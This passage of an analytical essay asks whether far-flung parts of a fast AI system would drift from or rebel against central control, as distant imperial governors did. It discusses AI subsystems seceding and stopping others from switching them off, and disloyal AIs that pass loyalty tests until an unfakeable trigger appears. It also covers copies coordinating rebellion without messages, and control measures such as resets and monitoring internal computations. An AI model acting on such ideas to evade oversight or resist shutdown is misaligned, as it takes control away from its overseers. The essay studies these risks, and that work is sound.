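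The workshop did not settle whether long delays rule out a single mind. Its report calls a federation the natural result of some designs, but adds that there may be no maximum size for a coherent brain if its organisation can adapt to the delays. Nobody has built anything of this kind, so these are educated guesses. Still, delay clearly limits how quickly a large system can act as one, and the designers can choose how often it has to do so.

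### Which decisions have to wait

A spread-out AI could place copies of itself wherever it expected to need a quick response. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that this allows fast local action but does not remove the delay in reaching agreement among the copies. He cites a theorem about computers that keep copies of the same data. When the link between them breaks, a computer can either refuse to act until the link is restored or carry on and risk contradicting the others. A governor cut off from his capital had the same two options.

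Mason tests how much of this waiting is necessary by simulating ten stations that keep one shared record: five on Earth, one on a satellite in low orbit, one on the Moon and three on Mars. To add a decision, a station first checks whether the others have already made a conflicting one, then sends them the new decision to record. To prevent contradictions, at least one station that replies to the check must also record the decision.

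In a simple design, every decision needs an answer from all four places, so nobody can decide anything while Mars is out of contact. Mason instead has the Earth's five stations keep the official record. A station anywhere else must hear from one station at its own level and one at every level closer to the Earth, so Mars has to wait for the Earth but never holds it up.

Mason's simulation cuts Mars off for fifteen minutes. The times below for the Earth and the Moon are his results, and those for Mars are calculated from his delays.

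| What a station wants to do | What it has to wait for | Time | At a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the shared record from the Earth | Other stations on the Earth | 0.18 seconds | 2 days |
| Add to it from the Moon | Two round trips to the Earth | 5.1 seconds | 2 months |
| Add to it from Mars | Two round trips to the Earth, with the link working | 12–89 minutes | 24–170 years |
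| Settle a purely Martian matter on Mars | Other stations on Mars | About 0.02 seconds | 6 hours |
| Read the copy of the record on Mars | Nothing | Immediate | Immediate |

When Mars was cut off, Earth, the satellite and the Moon completed every decision they attempted, and Mars completed none. Mars could still read its own copy of the record, but that copy lacked anything Earth had added since the break. A governor with a file of old orders was in much the same position.

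A decision must wait for a round trip only when it must not conflict with one that may have been made elsewhere. Designers can make these decisions rarer by dividing authority in advance, so that the subsystem on Mars settles Martian questions alone. They cannot do this for questions on which the subsystems on both planets must agree, such as who may use the only ship travelling between the planets.

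The advantage of keeping the record in one place also depends on good connections to it. When Mason linked the satellite to only three of the Earth's five stations, the satellite could still learn what the others had decided but could no longer add anything to the record. In the strictest version of the design, the failure of one Earth station stopped all new shared decisions, so Mason also tested a version that needs only four of the five.

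As a next step, Mason suggests that Earth could lend distant stations the right to write limited parts of the record. The emperor gave La Gasca similar authority in Peru by providing him with blank signed sheets. But the stations' rights would expire when contact was lost, which is when La Gasca's powers were most useful. Mason's simulated stations can crash or lose contact, but they never send false information or break the rules, so the study leaves open whether delay would change a distant station's goals.

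## Whether separated AI subsystems would act like distant governors

Mason's simulated stations kept to their rules however long they were cut off, because he had programmed them that way. Governors often broke theirs, and the widely separated parts of a fast AI might do the same. Set out in steps, the argument for expecting this is:

1. Delay stops the centre from correcting a distant part in time.
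2. Parts left to themselves come to hold different aims.
3. A part with different aims has the means to act on them.
4. So a widely spread AI will contain parts that pursue their own ends.

The conclusion is about the whole system, so the premises need not hold for every part. Suppose each of the three premises has an even chance of being true of any given part, independently of the others. On average, only one part in eight would then go its own way, but a system of twenty parts would have a 93 per cent chance of containing at least one that did. This calculation assumes that the parts vary independently of one another, which is roughly true of twenty governors. Twenty copies of one program are more likely to behave alike, which would bring the chance for the whole system closer to one in eight.

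### Correcting a part that is far away

Delay kept capitals from stopping sudden acts but left them time to stop slow ones, such as Corbulo's advance beyond the Rhine. Aims usually change slowly too. An official who came to side with the settlers around him did so over years, and a minister who noticed could replace him by letter. Delay therefore explains a sudden conquest much better than a gradual loss of loyalty, but the argument depends on it explaining both.

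A fast enough subsystem could change its aims while waiting for a reply, since on Mars it might do years of thinking before an answer arrived from Earth.

The subsystem could also wait, as several readers suggested in response to an online essay that compared a planet of sped-up minds to the Roman Empire. One wrote that an AI whose goals involve consulting the rest of the world can wait as long as that takes. Another said that a fast mind with nothing to do could sleep for a few milliseconds. A third thought that a mind's concern for the future depends on how long it expects to last rather than how fast it thinks, so a wait of many subjective years need not make it impatient.

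Boredom is a weak reason to expect a separated subsystem to act independently. But the ability to wait does not distinguish subsystems from governors. Tello de Sandoval suspended the New Laws in Mexico until he heard from Spain, while Frere could have waited in South Africa but chose not to. Waiting preserves central control only if the subsystem is already disposed to seek the centre's approval and the decision can be delayed. A subsystem that always waited would also lose the speed that made it worth building.

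A minister could dismiss a governor but could not undo the ways he had changed since leaving home. An operator, however, can restore an AI to an earlier saved state, although the order takes as long to arrive as any other message. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that keep memories and modify themselves, tested a partial restoration. The experimenters changed an agent's description of itself, let it build up 50 items of memory, and then put the original description back. In one run, its answers remained nearly as far from the original ones as they had been before the restoration.

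The leftover memories may have carried the change forward, though according to the paper, its way of measuring the difference could also explain the result. Clearing the memories as well gives the model its original input, so the change must disappear. A full restoration therefore also erases whatever the agent has learned about the place where it works.

### Copies and private interests

Most governors already had their own interests when they left home, and distance only gave them room to pursue those interests. But an AI subsystem could start as an exact copy of the system that sends it out, with no family, debts or career.

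An exact copy can still be a rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one human brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. If someone had copied Septimius Severus and sent the copy to Syria, each man would have wanted the throne for himself. Copies share a goal only if it is about something outside themselves, such as peace in the empire.

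### How a machine could keep its goal

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about how long an institution run by AI could stay faithful to its original purpose. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and cheaply as a person. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible. They also assume that people first learn how to give an AI the goals they intend, which was an unsolved problem when they wrote.

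They first argue that an institution could store an AI that had discussed its goal at length with the founders, and restart it whenever a new case arose. By comparison, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that arose after they died.

Keeping several copies of data and going with the majority can also make digital storage extremely reliable. Suppose each copy of a bit (a 0 or 1) has a 1 per cent chance of corruption. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and with five, about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits the building destroys every copy inside, so some copies have to be elsewhere. Running each step of a calculation on several machines and passing on the most common answer can protect it in the same way.

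Error correction prevents accidental changes, but Finnveden and colleagues stress that an AI could also change while working perfectly. To be useful, it has to learn new facts and revise its rules of thumb. If its goals are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as people's seem to be, learning might shift those goals. It might also change the meaning of the concepts that define them.

They propose keeping the institution on course even if individual AIs sometimes drift. It could reset them often to a tested state. Where a job needs long experience, copies with less experience could supervise the work and approve each result. Before an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them debate the decision. It could also test an AI's loyalty in simulated crises and examine its internal computations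 for signs that it had recognised the test.

Spain used cruder versions of some of these methods. It transferred officials after a few years, but they kept their memories and debts. No council could test many copies of a candidate in many simulated revolts before making him viceroy.

Testing could still miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw something its testers could not have faked, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI whenever such an input appears, or reading its intentions from its internal workings. They think it more likely than not that an institution could remove practically all the drift it wanted to, but they say they cannot rule out every source.

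Distance limits how far their plan can rely on central interpretation. For a complex goal, they would prefer that a central source interpret it and that every other AI try to do what that source wants. An unsure AI could ask the source, and one ruling would settle a dispute everywhere. But they recommend this only as far as the speed of light allows. If each part keeps its own version of the values, they think the parts are more likely to end up with slightly different values and perhaps come into conflict. For colonies too far apart to communicate, they rely on stable values at departure and on procedures, agreed in advance, for settling differences if two colonies ever meet.

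### Same program, different memories

Two copies of an AI stop being identical as soon as they have different experiences. In experiments on today's AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, different experiences had a large effect even though nobody retrained the model.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents biased memories and counted how often they then changed an important setting for the worse. To isolate the effect of the bias, it subtracted the rate of such changes with unbiased memories. If settings got worse in 50 per cent of trials with biased memories and 10 per cent with unbiased ones, for example, the drift would be 40 points. Every model drifted, and a small share of biased memories could do almost as much damage as a full set.

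Agents have become better at keeping an assigned goal under pressure. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift more on long tasks that put them under adversarial pressure, partly because they increasingly followed patterns from earlier in the task. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents running a simulated hedge fund mostly stuck to maximising its profits despite such pressure. But when they took over the records of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that such changes can reinforce themselves, because agents write their altered behaviour into a shared memory that influences what they do next.

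Copies with different histories can therefore behave differently, but these experiments varied memories, records and pressure, not message delay. In some of them, an agent picked up drift from another agent's records. A long delay would slow the spread of drift as well as its correction, much as the sea may have kept the legions in Britain out of the unrest of AD 69.

In an online exchange about large future civilisations, one side expected the parts to adapt to local conditions and develop different values. The other replied that the parts would share what they learned, because light is fast and information is easy to send. Sharing would probably keep them alike, but the hedge fund experiment suggests that they could all go wrong in the same way.

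Two parts could also keep the same goal but disagree about what it requires, as honest viceroys could when the Spanish crown's aims conflicted. An AI told to preserve democracy would eventually face a case its designers had not imagined. Drift would then be hard to distinguish from learning, because a better-informed AI should sometimes decide differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest watching for verdicts that depend on the order in which the AI heard the arguments. Another warning sign is that a less-informed copy would firmly reject a fair summary of the AI's plans.

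They add that an institution afraid of drift could avoid the troublesome question, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. A subsystem under such restrictions might stay loyal for a very long time, but it would be little help in an unforeseen crisis, which is when the centre most needs a local agent.

### A flaw in every copy

If ten governors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of rebelling, the chance that at least one rebels is 65 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Ten exact copies of an AI system facing the same temptation would either all rebel or all stay loyal, so the chance of at least one rebelling would fall to 10 per cent, while the chance of all ten rebelling would rise to 10 per cent.

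If every subsystem had the same flaw, the centre might have no reliable one to send against the others, and a majority vote among the copies would not help. No empire faced this problem in such a pure form. When the Rhine legions declared Vitellius emperor, other armies were still willing to fight them. Real copies would fall between these two cases, because their experiences would differ and whatever triggers the flaw might reach only a few of them.

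Copies might also cooperate without communicating. *Far coordination* suggests that distant parties who can't exchange messages could coordinate by relying on the fact that a calculation gives the same result wherever and whenever anyone runs it. A commenter elsewhere expects AIs to settle other stars with copies that stay similar enough to predict one another, and therefore to bargain instead of fighting. A centre that knew what a distant subsystem had seen could use its own copy to predict what that subsystem would do. But rebels could also coordinate this way, since copies with the same grievance might not need to ask each other to join, as Vindex had to ask Galba.

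### What a rebellious part would need

Just as a governor needed troops and money to rebel, a subsystem would need computers, power, machinery and a way to stop others from switching it off. Its designers decide how much of this to give it. A subsystem that only analyses telescope images could have very strange aims but little ability to act on them.

With enough machinery, however, a subsystem would need less support than a governor did. Gonzalo Pizarro lost Peru because so many of his men deserted, but a subsystem that controlled its machines directly would have no soldiers to persuade. Finnveden and colleagues see replacing people with machines as an advantage for the centre. Many governments have fallen because the army or the police joined a coup or let it happen, and AIs that shared the government's goal would do neither. Automation therefore strengthens whoever controls the machines,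 whether at the centre or far away.

Great distances would mostly help a subsystem that wanted to secede. One commenter argues that each star would be practically sovereign, because a ship sent to put down a rebellion would have to brake on arrival, and its engines would be bright enough for the defenders to see it coming and build an overwhelming number of weapons in time. To win, the attackers would need a large technological lead or secret codes for disabling the defenders. Nobody has attempted this kind of engineering, so the argument is speculative, and it wouldn't apply to a subsystem on another continent. Still, Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant AI institution might have to prevent unauthorised space travel, since anyone who escaped could build up a rival civilisation.

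### A watchman on every probe

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" for private activities in space, which assumes that governments can supervise from a distance. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, doubts that governments could continuously monitor even a settlement on Mars, and thinks communication delays may make some autonomy unavoidable on interstellar missions.

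*A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes sending a supervisor with every probe. It argues that "swift justice must be local" because punishment cannot keep order over millions of light years. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and respond, and they might prefer not to get involved.

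Every probe leaving the solar system would therefore carry a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would watch new factories and new AIs, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked, as long as they respected others' property in space, created no astronomical amount of suffering and did not destroy the universe. The last rule covers, for example, vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

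The online essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* gives a reason for demanding so much. If each of n star systems has a chance p of starting such a disaster in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million systems and a one-in-a-million chance each, that is 63 per cent, and the cumulative chance grows with each further period. The essay concludes that if such disasters are possible, one is practically certain eventually, so a system of government must travel with the settlers or ahead of them.

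This is inevitable only if the danger stays roughly constant. If the chance of disaster in the whole galaxy began at 1 per cent a century and halved every century, the total would never reach 2 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues describe one way the danger could fall, in which an institution stable enough to last a few decades uses that time to become more stable. The formula also assumes that the star systems are independent, which would be wrong if they all had copies of the same AI.

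The Spanish crown also stationed enforcers locally, including judges who could remove a viceroy without waiting for Spain. But the crown never made the judges stronger than everyone else, and they ultimately answered to Spain. A nightwatchman would permanently have the strongest force in its star system, and nobody at home could hold it to account soon enough to matter. The proposal deliberately creates a distant agent able to do whatever it wants, and relies on its aims never changing.

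Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It also worries about locking in a bad code. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress. Rogue actors could get around one that was too narrow or rewrite one that was too easy to change.

Identical nightwatchmen might also share a bug. Different designs would reduce that danger, but each extra design might have its own flaw, and a single failure could destroy everything. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and all time, to be far below one. With a billion colonies, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in each would give one expected failure.

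Another drawback is that the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in its star system. Some people would consider this surveillance incompatible with freedom or privacy, even if the nightwatchman prohibited very little.

Delay would also cause trouble whenever the code changed. The nightwatchmen are supposed to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, but a new rule would reach the colonies at very different times, and each nightwatchman would have to judge whether the message was genuine. Tang commanders had a similar problem in 756, when two emperors were issuing orders. Forethought notes that, as the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually receive no messages from the centre.

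It also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. Spain's American empire survived longer delays, but even the longest delays in past empires are a poor guide to delays of thousands of years.

### Governors of India in an online debate

In an online discussion about whether an AI could take over the world, one participant used the governors of India as an example. The participant doubted that anyone could control the world without very good communications, and thought long-distance delegation might work only if the agents shared a doctrine and an upbringing. A ruler who sends a governor to India can roughly predict what he will do, because the ruler knows how he was raised. A governor from another culture might respond to an order to raise morale by putting heads on poles at the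 city gate. If the ruler protested, he would wait half a year for a reply from a governor who was bewildered by the objection.

The other participant accepted these difficulties but thought they changed little, because kings often had trouble controlling their governors in India and it was still "game over" for the conquered peoples. The first participant replied that this was an odd description even of colonialism, given how the world looks today.

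Copies of an AI would share an upbringing more fully than any group of people, so the first participant's doubts apply more to an AI that rules through people or other kinds of AI. Still, Xu's finding that well-connected governors raised less revenue suggests that a shared upbringing did not guarantee good service among humans.

The second participant was talking about the conquered people, not the king's control. Wellesley's disobedience to the Directors did nothing to help the Nawab of Oudh. Likewise, people would not necessarily be safer if the parts of a powerful AI grew independent of each other.

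*Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* suggests that advanced alien civilisations would resemble compact city-states. It claims that every historical empire fell partly because it disregarded the limits of resources and communication. This is too sweeping, since Spain lost its American provinces only after its government at home had collapsed. The paper itself calls it doubtful that anything in human history resembles the usual path of advanced civilisations.

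### Testing the argument on Earth

Researchers could test on Earth whether delay changes an AI's aims. They could give identical agents the same long task and the same local experiences, but delay a supervisor's replies by a second in one group and a day in the other. Any consistent difference in the agents' aims would then come from the delay. They could repeat the test with agents that started with their own aims, as most governors did. Neither Mason nor the studies of drifting agents tested this, so the claim that delay itself would turn one part of an AI against another still rests almost entirely on analogy.

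A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested a larger trial, in which everyone's resources would grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what had gone wrong. It would take about seven more steps to give each person a full share of a Dyson swarm, a set of solar collectors around the sun. Such a trial could expose many failures of government before anyone left for another star. But messages between the planets take hours at most, so it would not show how people behave when an answer takes years.
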